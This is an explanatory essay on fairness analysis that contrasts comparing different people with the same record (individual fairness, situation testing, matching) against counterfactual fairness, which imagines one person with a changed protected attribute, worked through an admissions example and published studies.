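# Changing a Protected Attribute in Fairness Analysis: Comparing Different People or Imagining One Person Changed

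## The two comparisons and the terms they need

Fairness analysis is the study of whether decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a college place, depend on characteristics that ought to make no difference. These characteristics are called protected attributes, and the standard examples are race, sex, age and disability. Much of fairness analysis concerns causal claims. If someone says that a college rejected an applicant because of her race, part of what they mean is that the college would have admitted her had her race been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so analysts have to use a substitute.

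Analysts have two main ways of changing a protected attribute. In an across-individual comparison, the analyst compares a college applicant with people of a different race who have the same record, and looks at how the college treated them. In a within-person comparison, the analyst changes the applicant's own race in a model of how her record came about, works out what else about her would have changed, and asks what the college would have done then. The two comparisons estimate different quantities and can lead to opposite verdicts on the same decision rule.

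### An admissions case

Suppose a college admits people by test score. Every applicant belongs to group 0 or group 1. Members of group 1 went to worse schools, and the worse schooling takes 10 points off each member's score. With ability on the same scale as the test:

- score = ability − 10 for someone in group 1
- score = ability for someone in group 0

Suppose an applicant from group 1 scores 70. One comparison is between how the college treats her and how it treats an applicant from group 0 who also scored 70. The other is between how the college treats her and how it would have treated her had she belonged to group 0. The first comparison requires only the college's files, but the second also requires the equations, because no file describes her as a member of group 0.

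This pattern is common in real cases, though the equations are never this simple. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a university that wants to use grades and exam results to predict how well students will do after they graduate. The university believes that social discrimination by gender affects grades, and that students' latent talent also affects them, independently of gender. Talent corresponds to ability in the earlier example.

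### The terms

The protected attribute in the admissions case is group membership. Kusner and colleagues assume that the protected attributes have been chosen before the mathematics starts. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote that paper, calls the choice a value judgement that no automated procedure should make in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). So someone has to decide whether group membership deserves protection before the analysis begins, because no calculation can settle that for the college.

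A causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable that the analyst observes, giving that variable as a function of its causes. Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, write it as a triple (U, V, F): V for the observed variables, U for the background factors, F for the equations. In the admissions case V contains the group, A, and the score, X. The two lines above collapse into one equation,

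X = U − 10A,

where U is ability. Strictly, A has an equation too, with background causes of its own (who the applicant's parents were, for instance), but nothing in the case depends on it.

Background factors are everything about a person that the protected attribute does not cause and the model does not record. Ability is a background factor here only by assumption. If bad schools had damaged the applicant's ability, and not just her test performance, then her ability would be a consequence of her group, and the analyst would have to look for U among the traits she had before she started school. People who agree on all the data in the college's files can still disagree about whether group membership affects ability.

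The score, by contrast, is a downstream feature, meaning that group membership affects it, in this case through schooling. In many real datasets, it is hard to find a recorded feature that is not downstream. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 American law students that recorded their entrance exam scores, earlier grades and first-year law school grades. They believed that race and sex had biased all three, so they had no observed feature they could treat as unaffected by these attributes. In one of their models, they therefore postulated an unobserved variable, which they called knowledge, as a common cause of the three results.

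An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value without changing its causes. To intervene on the applicant's group in the model, the analyst replaces the equation that determines it with A = 0, leaves the applicant's ability and the score equation unchanged, and recomputes the score. Pearl writes this intervention as do(A = 0).

Intervening on a variable differs from looking up people who already have a particular value of it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), a review by the same four researchers, illustrates the difference with a third variable that influences both the supposed cause and its effect. To apply this to the admissions case, suppose people in the north are more likely to belong to group 0 and, for unrelated reasons, have more of the ability that the test measures. The group 0 members in the files would then have a higher average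 score than the whole population would have if everyone's group were set to 0, because northerners are overrepresented in group 0. A randomised experiment removes this problem because the experimenter sets the variable, which cuts the link between it and its usual causes. Nobody can randomise race or sex in that way, and there is a long dispute about what it would mean to set them.

### Only one potential outcome is on file

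The applicant has a score as a member of group 1, and the equations give the score she would have had as a member of group 0. These two scores are her potential outcomes. The college's decisions about her in each case are a second pair of potential outcomes, and a complaint of unfairness is about this second pair.

The vocabulary comes from the statistics of experiments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets it out for a unit u and two treatments, t and c. ("Treatment" here means the supposed cause, such as a drug or a teaching programme, and not the way in which a college treats somebody.) Each unit has a response it would show under t and a response it would show under c, and the causal effect of t on that unit is the difference:

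Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative. The effect of belonging to group 1 on the applicant's score is defined only in comparison with belonging to group 0. If there were five groups, she would have five potential scores, and an analyst would have to say which two they were comparing.

Nobody ever sees both terms of the subtraction, a difficulty Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth-grader who takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her teachers learn that score, but they can never learn what she would have scored had she spent that year on the standard programme. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in the chapter *Causality*, similarly explain that outcomes are called "potential" because, before anyone acts, any of them could still come to be observed, though at most one ever is.

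Because the admissions case comes with its equations, one can fill in the entries that a real analyst would have to leave blank.

| | Ability | Score as a member of group 1 | Score as a member of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant from group 1 | 80 | 70 (on file) | 80 |
| Applicant from group 0 | 70 | 60 | 70 (on file) |

The college has two of these six numbers.

Holland described two ways to make causal inferences despite this problem, both of which rest on assumptions that usually cannot be tested. One, which he called the scientific solution, is to assume that things are alike in the ways that matter. For example, a physicist assumes that a piece of equipment will respond today as it did yesterday, or that two carefully prepared samples would respond identically. Holland called the second assumption unit homogeneity. An analyst who copied the group 0 applicant's score into the blank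 for the group 1 applicant would be relying on unit homogeneity, which is false here because the two applicants have different abilities.

The statistical solution replaces the effect on a single unit with an average effect across units. Some units receive t and others receive c, and if they are assigned at random, the difference between the two group averages estimates that average effect. The two averages come from different people. Clinical trials use this method, and it works well for their purpose, but Holland pointed out that when effects vary a lot from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about.

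That warning applies to the applicant. Her missing score can be listed as 80 only because, by stipulation, bad schooling lowers the score of *every* member of group 1 by exactly 10 points, which Holland called the assumption of constant effect. If bad schooling instead lowered half the members' scores by 20 points and left the rest unchanged, the average loss would still be 10, but her missing score would be either 90 or 70, and we couldn't tell which from the average.

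Fairness analyses that define potential outcomes for a protected attribute use this framework in a way that Holland rejected. He held that schooling can be a cause of a test score but that a student's race or gender cannot, because a unit with a different attribute would no longer be the same unit. On his view, a claim that somebody did well "because she is a woman" only reports an association across the units of a population.

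### What "the same person" means in a model

The within-person comparison requires the same person on both sides, and the formal work uses the term "unit" to define what counts as the same. Loftus and colleagues define a unit as a snapshot of a system in a specific context, "such as a person at a particular instant in time". Imbens and Rubin define it in much the same way and conclude that the same person at another time is a different unit. They call it a fundamental mistake to think otherwise. Someone who takes an aspirin for Monday's headache and none for Tuesday's, then compares the results, is comparing two units, because the headaches, the time of day or the person's sensitivity to the drug may have differed.

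Following one person through time is therefore not a within-person comparison in the strict sense. If the applicant could move from group 1 to group 0 next year and sit the test again, her two scores would belong to two different units. The difference between them might be very good evidence about the effect of group membership, but it would not be the effect itself.

Loftus and colleagues also give a working version of the definition for use in calculations. In this version, a unit is a particular set of values for the background factors. Once those values and any interventions are set, the equations determine every other variable. In the admissions case, ability is the only background factor that matters, so "the same person, in group 0" means an ability of 80 with A set to 0.

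Silva notes that two traditions use the letter u for different things. Holland uses it as a label for a row of data, such as "applicant number 3". Pearl sometimes uses it that way and sometimes uses it for a value of the background factors, which two people could logically share. Under Holland's labelling, a second applicant, in group 0 and with an ability of 80, would be a different unit from the first. Under the working definition, nothing in the model would distinguish that second applicant from the first applicant as she would have been in group 0. Whether that is a defect depends on the model's purpose. The definition may be all that is needed to predict a test score, but it leaves out almost everything about who the applicant would have been.

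### Where the distinction entered machine learning

Kusner and colleagues wrote their paper to propose counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a prediction for a person have the same distribution as it would have had with a different protected attribute. In the main text they stress that this differs substantially from comparing different individuals who happen to match on the recorded features. The explanation is in the first section of the supplement, which contrasts two expressions. Write Ŷ for the prediction on which the college acts, E for an average, and a vertical bar for "among people with". In the terms of the admissions case, one expression is

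E[Ŷ | do(A = 1), X = 70] − E[Ŷ | do(A = 0), X = 70].

The two halves of this comparison contain different people, even though the intervention in each half makes it look causal. People who score 70 after an intervention puts them in group 1 have an ability of 80, while those who score 70 after an intervention puts them in group 0 have an ability of 70. Ability has to change because the score is held fixed while the group changes. Kusner and colleagues describe this as "a comparison across individuals, not within an individual". The supplement uses the equation X = A + U to show this, which has the same form as the admissions case if A takes the values −10 and 0.

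The other expression is

E[Ŷ(A←1) | A = 1, X = 70] − E[Ŷ(A←0) | A = 1, X = 70],

where Ŷ(A←0) is the prediction that would have resulted had the person's group been 0. Here the part after the bar is identical in both halves. It describes the applicant as she actually is, in group 1 with a score of 70, and its role is to convey what the record reveals about her ability. That ability then stays put while the group changes, and the score is free to move. So the across-individual comparison holds the downstream feature fixed and lets the background factors differ, and the within-person comparison does the reverse.

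The 2017 paper called the first expression a perfectly valid way of doing decision analysis. Silva, who co-wrote it, later took a harsher view. He calls the contrast nonsensical as a statement about a person, since the same person will not in general have the same score in both groups, and allows that at best it compares two groups of people who coincide on X. He thinks each half can be useful separately, for example to predict what will happen to someone who was put in group 1 and now has a score of 70, but he objects to subtracting one from the other.

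*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2022) questions whether the second expression is as individual as it looks. It separates unit-level from population-level versions of counterfactual fairness, and observes that the 2017 paper announces an individual-level definition but also speaks of a distribution over possible predictions. If luck on the day affects the score, a record of "group 1, 70 points" fits an applicant with an ability of 80 and average luck, or one with an ability of 85 and bad luck that lowered the score by five points. The averages cover everyone the applicant might be, given that record.

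Silva replies that the comparison is still within a unit. He concedes that the two distributions could match while some individual's two predictions differ, but he thinks this happens only in useless scenarios, such as when the prediction uses a separate source of random noise in each world. He seems to be right about a college that applies a fixed rule to the recorded group and score. Every possible applicant who fits the applicant's record gets the same actual decision, so the distributions can match only if each of them would have got that decision in the other group too.

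## Comparing different people with the same record

Every across-individual method needs a rule for which people count as having the same record. This is easy if a college stores only a test score. But if it stores forty facts about each applicant, probably no two applicants match on all of them, and the analyst needs a way to decide who is close enough. The methods differ mainly in how they define closeness and in what is calculated from the comparison.

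### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar decisions. Researchers now call this individual fairness. The method needs a decision rule M, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a similarity metric d, which gives each pair of people a distance, near 0 if they are alike and near 1 if they are very different. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

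D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest choice of D is the difference between their chances of a yes. So the rule may treat two people differently, but by no more than the distance between them.

Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the similarity metric ignores wealth, so the distance between them is about 0.01. An algorithm gives the richer applicant a score of 0.9 and the poorer one 0.7. It fails the test of individual fairness because the 0.2 difference in their scores is far larger than the distance between them. A sharp cutoff would usually fail too. If a college admits everyone who scores 70 and nobody who scores 69, the chance of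 admission jumps from 0 to 1 between two people whom most metrics would treat as similar.

An auditor can check an existing rule against the inequality and list the pairs that violate it. A designer can search the rules that satisfy it for every pair and choose the one that best serves the decision-maker's aims. At least one rule always satisfies it, because a college could give everyone the same chance. Fleisher objects that a system that recommends rejecting every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet the able ones could rightly complain. Such a rule meets the fairness condition, and the designer's search would normally discard it only because it serves the college badly.

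The comparison depends almost entirely on where the metric d comes from. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They called justifying the assumption that such a metric is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework. An analyst can build a rough metric by hand. For example, the hiring metric in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) includes the gap between two candidates' job experience, divided by the largest such gap in the dataset. Fifteen years after the original proposal, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the difficulty of learning the metric as a barrier to using individual fairness in practice. Their algorithm learns it from people's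 answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?" In their experiments, a rule that was fair by the estimated metric was about as fair by the true one.

That result assumes that there is a true metric and that people's answers differ from it only by chance. Fleisher doubts that their errors are random, because psychologists have found systematic biases in such judgements, and collecting more answers from people who share a bias does not remove it. He also argues that some moral values have no common scale. If so, no single number can express how similar two people are.

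Comparisons between groups are the hardest. Dwork and colleagues think machine learning can largely supply the distances between members of the same group, but that placing members of different groups relative to each other may take human insight. They suggest building a metric for the general population first and then assigning each member of the protected group a position in it. An expert could then place the group 1 applicant who scored 70 beside group 0 applicants who scored 80. Dwork and colleagues note that some admissions offices already do something similar by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Individual fairness therefore does not require taking the record at face value. But the inequality does not tell an expert how much bad schooling affects scores, which the expert needs to know to choose between adding 5 points and adding 10.

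### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a field method. An investigator who suspects a landlord of discrimination sends two testers to rent the same flat. The testers are alike in everything that might influence the landlord except, say, race, and the investigator records how the landlord responds to each. In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) call this method quasi-experimental because the investigator does not control everything, such as who else applies for the flat.

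Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted the idea to existing records. For each person in a dataset, their method finds the most similar people inside the protected group and the most similar people outside it, and compares the decisions that the two sets received. Suppose the college refused the group 1 applicant who scored 70, and she complains. An analyst might find:

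| | Refused | Admitted | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her 8 nearest neighbours in group 1 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Her 8 nearest neighbours in group 0 | 2 | 6 | 25% |

The result is the difference between the refusal rates, here 50 percentage points. If it exceeds a threshold, the analyst labels the applicant a possible victim of discrimination. Qureshi and colleagues leave the threshold to the law or a court.

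Using sixteen people instead of two reduces the influence of chance. If the eight refusals had fallen at random among the sixteen neighbours, a gap at least this large against group 1 would still occur about one time in fifteen, so the result is only suggestive. A real analyst would want more neighbours, but the added ones would resemble the applicant less.

*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) gives a common form for neighbour-based audits: find each person's k nearest neighbours, score the person's prediction against each of theirs, and combine the k scores into one number. The result depends heavily on where the neighbours come from. The consistency measure takes the nearest people from any group, and *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) gives an example where this fails. Suppose all the white residents of a city live in one neighbourhood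 and all the non-white residents in another, and a bank accepts everyone from the first and refuses everyone from the second. Each person's nearest neighbours got the same decision as that person, so the measure finds no discrimination unless k is very large.

Situation testing avoids this by searching in both groups, though in such a city the nearest neighbours from the other group may not be similar at all. Qureshi and colleagues let the analyst set a maximum distance, but a strict limit may leave nobody to compare.

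### Matching, weighting and regression

The eight neighbours from each group still differ from the applicant, and these differences may explain some of the gap. Qureshi and colleagues adjust for this with propensity scores. A propensity score e(x) is the probability that somebody with recorded features x belongs to the protected group, and they estimate it by logistic regression. They then weight each neighbour from outside the protected group in proportion to e(x) / (1 − e(x)), so that people whose records are typical of the protected group count for more.

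Suppose the college also records how many advanced courses each applicant took, and group 1 applicants usually took fewer. The two group 0 neighbours whom the college refused had taken few, so the model gives them a propensity score of 0.75 and a weight of 3. The other six have a score of 0.5 and a weight of 1. The weighted refusal rate in group 0 is therefore 6/12, or 50 percent, and the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25. Qureshi and colleagues call this adjusted gap the causal risk difference. If it is far from zero, they conclude that either group membership affected the decision or the analyst left out a relevant feature.

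Regression does much the same work with an equation. The analyst fits, for instance,

chance of admission = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × A,

and reads b₂ as the gap between people in different groups who have the same score. This uses the whole dataset and yields an answer even where few applicants resemble each other, but at the price of assuming that the equation has the right shape. Matching avoids that assumption by pairing each person with the closest available person from the other group, and some analysts pair two whole groups at once by a technique called optimal transport.

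### The conditional effect

Kusner and colleagues contrast two expressions in their supplement, and the first puts this kind of comparison into causal notation. It is the gap in average prediction between people who have record x after an intervention sets the attribute to a and people who have record x after an intervention sets it to a′. Computing it requires a causal model, which the analyst uses to set everyone's attribute to a and work out the resulting records. The analyst averages the predictions for the people whose record is now x, then does the same with a′ and subtracts.

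If nothing influences both the attribute and the other variables, setting the attribute to a gives the same average as looking up people whose attribute is already a. The expression then equals the average prediction for group a members with record x, minus the average for group a′ members with record x. An analyst can estimate both averages from the files by exact matching, without a causal model.

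In the supplement's example, where X = A + U, Kusner and colleagues use a prediction that depends only on the background factor, Ŷ = λU. The conditional effect is then λ(a′ − a), which the paper prints with the opposite sign. It is not zero, even though changing the attribute would not change anyone's own prediction.

### Which people the methods select

When the attribute affects the record, all of these methods may compare people who have the same record but differ in ability. In the admissions case, a member of group 1 has 10 points more ability than a member of group 0 with the same score. The eight group 1 neighbours in the situation test are therefore more able than the eight group 0 neighbours, yet the college refused them three times as often. Even with no gap in refusal rates, the more able group would have had no better chance of admission.

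Luck makes the pattern less exact but doesn't remove it. Suppose ability and luck vary equally, both follow bell curves, and average ability is 70 in both groups. A group 1 applicant with a score of 70 is then 10 points above her group's average score. The best guess is that half of this is ability and half is luck, which puts her ability at 75. The best guess for a group 0 applicant with the same score is 70, so the matched applicants still differ in ability, now by 5 points on average.

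Matching on more features does not necessarily help. If worse schools offer fewer advanced courses, the weighting that halved the gap in the example did so by removing a second consequence of group membership. Statisticians who use matching to estimate effects have a rule, repeated by Loftus and colleagues, that people should be matched on features the supposed cause does not affect. This rule is easy to follow in a drug trial, where doctors can measure everything before the first dose, but it leaves little to match on in a college's or an employer's files, where race or sex affects most features.

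Qureshi and colleagues break the rule in analyzing a salary dataset. They treat working hours as a confounding variable because hours predict both an employee's sex and salary. But a confounder has to *influence* both, and working hours don't influence sex. If women work fewer hours because of their sex, for instance because they do more of the childcare, then hours are a downstream feature, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect that the analysis is meant to measure.

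One might still want to adjust for hours, because an employer may pay less for less work. The same difficulty arises with the 1973 Berkeley admissions figures, which Loftus and colleagues review. The university admitted about 44.3 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6 percent of the women. Within each department the rates were about the same, and the overall gap arose because more women applied to the most selective departments. There is therefore no sign of bias by the departments when men and women who applied to the same one are compared. However, the researchers who first analysed the figures concluded that socialisation and education steer women towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. Comparing applicants within a department makes sense if the complaint is about admissions officers, but it leaves out part of the answer if the complaint is about everything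 that being a woman did to someone's chances.

Some methods are meant to correct the record before matching people. One variant in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) shifts the disadvantaged group's scores until both groups have the same average, then pairs people across groups. In the admissions case, this adds the right 10 points if the groups have equal average ability. It adds too many if group 0 has higher average ability, for instance because it has more northerners. The shift rests on the causal assumption that the whole difference between the averages is due to unfairness. Zhang et al. (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, make their causal assumptions explicit and use a causal graph to help decide how similar two people are. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, go further and look for the other group's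 neighbours around a computed version of the complainant instead of her actual record.

### Why analysts still use them

This method has the advantage of comparing real people, so anyone can look up the sixteen neighbours and check what the college decided. Two analysts who disagree about whether bad schooling damages ability or only test performance will still calculate the same 50-point gap. They would have to settle that disagreement before making a within-person comparison.

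Loftus and colleagues prefer individual-level definitions, but they acknowledge a more technical version of this advantage. A group average does not require an untestable assumption about how one person's potential outcomes are related. The conditional effect still requires assumptions about what influences what, but experiments could in principle test many of them.

These methods are also good at catching one kind of unfairness. If two applicants have the same record and a college admits only the one from group 0, something other than the record made the difference. Group membership is an obvious possible cause, though an interview missing from the files could also explain it. A model of the applicants' schooling seems unlikely to add anything to that finding.

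Comparing different people with the same record fits the Aristotelian principle of justice that like cases should be treated alike, which Fleisher connects to individual fairness. But he points out that someone has to decide which differences are relevant before they can say which cases are alike. In his example, the designers leave family wealth out of the similarity metric because they already think counting it would be unfair. He concludes that similarity can't define fairness, since judging similarity depends on a prior judgement about what is fair. This seems right, but it is a smaller problem for an audit than for a definition of fairness, because a court or regulator may well already have a list of relevant features.

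### Matching in credit decisions

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, a study of lending, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) ask whether a model relies on the same features when it assesses people from different groups. They pair each person with a real person from the other group who has the same outcome label (for example, whether the borrower was creditworthy) and the closest financial features. They chose this over switching an applicant's recorded race or sex because many other features are correlated with it for historical reasons, so switching it might produce a combination that rarely occurs. Matching also let them avoid building a causal model, but they state, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity."

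Each pair receives a score for how differently the features contributed to the model's output for the two people, from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (opposite patterns). On German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, an ordinary neural network scored 0.56. About 68 percent of people got the same prediction as their match but through a different pattern of contributions. Three established fairness methods raised that share to about 90 percent, while training the network to keep the patterns similar cut it to 17 percent. On American mortgage records from 2024, the same training reduced the score from 0.36–0.40 to 0.26.

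Their choice of features settles much of the analysis before any calculation. They exclude postcodes because of the history of segregation, but keep income. Their financial features for German Credit include age, a standard example of a protected attribute. In Adult Income, a dataset from the 1994 American census, the features include working hours and occupation, and the label is whether someone earned more than $50,000. They therefore match a woman who earned more than that only with men who did too, so the comparison leaves out any effect of sex on reaching that income.

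The scores are also hard to interpret because the search for a match uses only the financial features, while the comparison of patterns covers all of them. Two matched people in Adult Income can differ in education or marital status, so a model that used education the same way for men and women could still get a score above zero. Popoola and Sheppard say match quality limits this leftover difference, but they measure match quality on the financial features alone.

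### Two meanings of "counterfactual fairness"

Popoola and Sheppard call the matched person a "counterfactual", although this is a different, real person. This usage has also given "counterfactual fairness" a second meaning. In *Fairness*, part of Google's machine learning course, the term means that a model makes the same prediction for two examples that are identical except for a sensitive attribute. The course's example has 100 college applicants, only six of whom have a recorded group. That is too few to compare acceptance rates between groups, but an analyst can still look for a majority candidate and a minority candidate with identical qualifications and check whether the model treats them alike. Google recommends the check for finding individual discrepancies that don't show up in averages, and warns that correcting a few pairs may not fix a bias against a whole group.

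Google's check compares different people, whereas Kusner and colleagues introduced the term "counterfactual fairness" for a comparison that imagines the same person with a different attribute. The two definitions agree if the attribute affects nothing else that the model uses. Otherwise they can disagree, because a model that predicts from the test score alone always passes Google's check but can fail Kusner's if group membership affected the scores.

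The second usage also appears in research on language models. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) links its tests to the idea that two otherwise identical individuals should not be treated differently solely because of a sensitive attribute. When a developer reports that a model is counterfactually fair, readers can usually tell which definition was used by checking for a causal model, which the definition by Kusner and colleagues requires and Google's check does not.

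## Changing the attribute within one person

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it, compares a prediction about a person with one that nobody has observed. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with attribute a and record x,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take.

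The definition requires that, given what the record shows about a person, each prediction be as likely as it would have been had the person's attribute been different. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) take this to mean that, among applicants of the same race with the same score, a college must admit the same share as it would have admitted had their race been different. Whether this reading still concerns a single person is disputed.

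The definition does not ask for accuracy. As Nilforoshan and colleagues point out, a college that admitted people by lottery would satisfy it.

A related test adds the actual decision to the evidence. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give a hiring example: if an employer hired a white applicant, how likely is it that the employer would still have hired him had he been non-white? Kusner and colleagues think this test is useful for judging an existing process. It doesn't suit the design of a new one, because a predictor that hasn't been built yet has made no decisions to use as evidence.

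### The three steps

Pearl's procedure for computing what would have happened has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. For the group 1 applicant who scored 70, they are as follows.

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the record. The score equation is X = U − 10A, and she has X = 70 and A = 1, so her ability U is 80.
2. Action: replace the equation for her group with A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream of the attribute. Her score becomes 80 − 0 = 80.

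The analyst then applies the college's rule to both records. If the college admits everyone who scores at least 75, it rejects her with a score of 70 but would have admitted her with an 80, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. One such record is enough to show this, because the definition must hold for every record.

When the attribute affects several features in a record, the analyst recomputes them in causal order. For instance, if schools use test scores to decide who may take advanced courses, the analyst recomputes the test score before the list of courses.

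If luck also affects the score, the analyst can no longer work out her ability in the first step, only that her ability and luck add up to 80. But her score in group 0 would still have been 80, whatever the split between them, because her luck stays the same too. The split would matter if bad schooling lowered able applicants' scores more than other applicants' scores.

To audit a rule on a whole dataset, an analyst can repeat the steps for everyone and count the decisions that switch. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), the positive switch rate is the share of refused people whom the rule would accept after the change, and the negative switch rate is the share of accepted people whom it would refuse. If the college refused 200 applicants from group 1, and 60 of them would have reached 75 as members of group 0, the positive switch rate for group 1 is 30 percent.

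### Rules that pass by construction

The simplest way to build a rule that satisfies the definition is to use only features that the attribute does not cause, which Kusner and colleagues prove is sufficient. Let W be such a feature. Both sides of the definition use the same evidence about the person, so abduction gives the background factors the same distribution on both sides. The action step replaces only the equation for A. The equation for W contains neither A nor anything that A influences, so the prediction step returns the same W whatever value A has. Any function of W, or of several such features, therefore also stays the same.

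These features include background factors. A college that admitted people by ability would pass. In this case, it can work out everyone's ability by adding 10 points to group 1's scores.

Under the lemma, a lender could use the race of an applicant's mother and still satisfy counterfactual fairness, because the mother's race influences the applicant's race and not the reverse. Kusner and colleagues attribute this seemingly wrong result to an incomplete list of protected attributes, which they say should have included the mother's race.

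Counterfactual fairness can also rule out a perfectly accurate prediction. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, and people without jobs default on their loans more often. Group membership is then a cause of default, so a bank that used perfect predictions of default to decide on loans would violate the definition. Kusner and colleagues accept this and want the bank to predict only from factors that group membership does not cause. They admit that banks may consider it unfair to have to lend at rates that don't match the chances of repayment.

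### The red car

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A rule may use a downstream feature if the attribute's influence cancels out, as Kusner and colleagues illustrate with car insurance.

An insurer wants to predict accident rates, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars, X. People of a certain race, A, prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In linear form,

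X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

where none of the coefficients is zero and race is unrelated to aggression.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and regresses Y on X alone. The prediction is λX, with

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U),

where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. This λ is not zero, because a red car is some evidence of aggression. Changing a driver's race from a to a′ changes X by α(a′ − a), and so changes the prediction by λα(a′ − a). The rule fails, and if red cars raise the premium, it charges some drivers more for a taste in colour that has nothing to do with how they drive.

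Now suppose the insurer includes race. Since U = (X − αA)/β, the accident rate is exactly

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A,

and a regression on X and A will find these coefficients. For a driver with aggression U whose race is set to a, the prediction is

(γ/β)(αa + βU) − (αγ/β)a = γU.

The terms containing a cancel, so the prediction is the same for every race. The insurer has to give the model information about race to stop race from affecting the premium. In the admissions case, α is −10 and β is 1. If later success depended only on ability, the same regression would in effect give group 1 a 10-point bonus.

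This works because race affects the colour of the car but not accidents. Including the attribute corrects for biased features, but it can't correct for a biased outcome. In the university example from Kusner and colleagues, discrimination also affects success after graduation, so Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A then reproduces the term ηA, and changing the attribute changes the prediction by η(a′ − a). The prediction also changes if the downstream feature affects the outcome. In their policing example, segregation influences where people live, and the police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model that predicts arrests from neighbourhood and race fails too.

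### How much to assume

The red-car calculation relies on assumed equations. An analyst with real data has to decide how much to assume, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption.

- **Level 1.** Use only recorded features that the attribute does not cause. The analyst needs to know which features those are, but does not need any equations.
- **Level 2.** Postulate background variables with a real-world meaning, and say how they influence the recorded features, allowing for some randomness. Each record then gives a range of plausible values for the person's background variable. The analyst draws many values from that range, trains the predictor on them, and averages the predictions for each new person.
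- **Level 3.** Write each recorded feature as a function of its causes plus an error term. The record then fixes the error term exactly, and the analyst uses it as an input. Ability in the admissions case is an error term of this sort.

Moving up a level lets the predictor use more of the record but requires assumptions that data may not be able to test. At Level 2, much depends on what the analyst takes the background variable to be. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues model 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014 with a single hidden factor, independent of race, which they label "criminality". They offer this as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it.

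In their main example, they predicted first-year grades using the law student survey, which covered 163 schools. Level 1 was no use because they assumed that race and sex affected every academic result. At Level 2 they inferred each student's knowledge. At Level 3 they predicted earlier grades and entrance exam scores from race and sex, then used the differences between each student's actual and predicted results as inputs. They compared these two models with two ordinary ones.

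| Inputs to the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Earlier grades and exam scores only | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 |
| Leftover parts of grades and exam scores (Level 3) | 0.918 |

The error here is the root-mean-square error, roughly how far a typical prediction is from the actual grade. The least accurate fair model has an error about 6 percent larger than that of the model that uses all the variables. Some of that difference may not be a real loss of accuracy, because the errors are measured against first-year grades that Kusner and colleagues thought were biased. A model that uses a student's race can predict the bias too.

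Checking fairness was harder, since nobody could look up the grades a student would have had as a member of another race. Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey, and used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex. They compared the two ordinary models' predictions across the simulated pairs. When race changed, the predictions of the model with all the features shifted, and those of the model without race and sex shifted somewhat less. Neither model's predictions shifted much when sex changed, because the fitted Level 2 model gave sex very little effect on grades or exam scores. The experiment therefore measured how unfair the ordinary models would be if the Level 2 model were right. Kusner and colleagues defended this as normal practice in causal inference research, where simulations usually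 come from a model that the method assumes.

Later researchers have looked for ways to use downstream features without discarding so much information. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two methods that combine a person's actual record with the computed one. The first combines the two records in a way that ignores their order, such as averaging them. The applicant has an actual score of 70 and a computed score of 80. Had she belonged to group 0, her actual score would have been 80 and her computed score 70, so a prediction based on the combined scores would not change. The second method averages the predictions from the two records, with weights that depend on how common each attribute value is. Both methods still need a causal model to produce the computed score.

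### Choosing what else changes

The three steps let everything downstream of the attribute change with it, but an analyst could instead let only some of those things change, or none.

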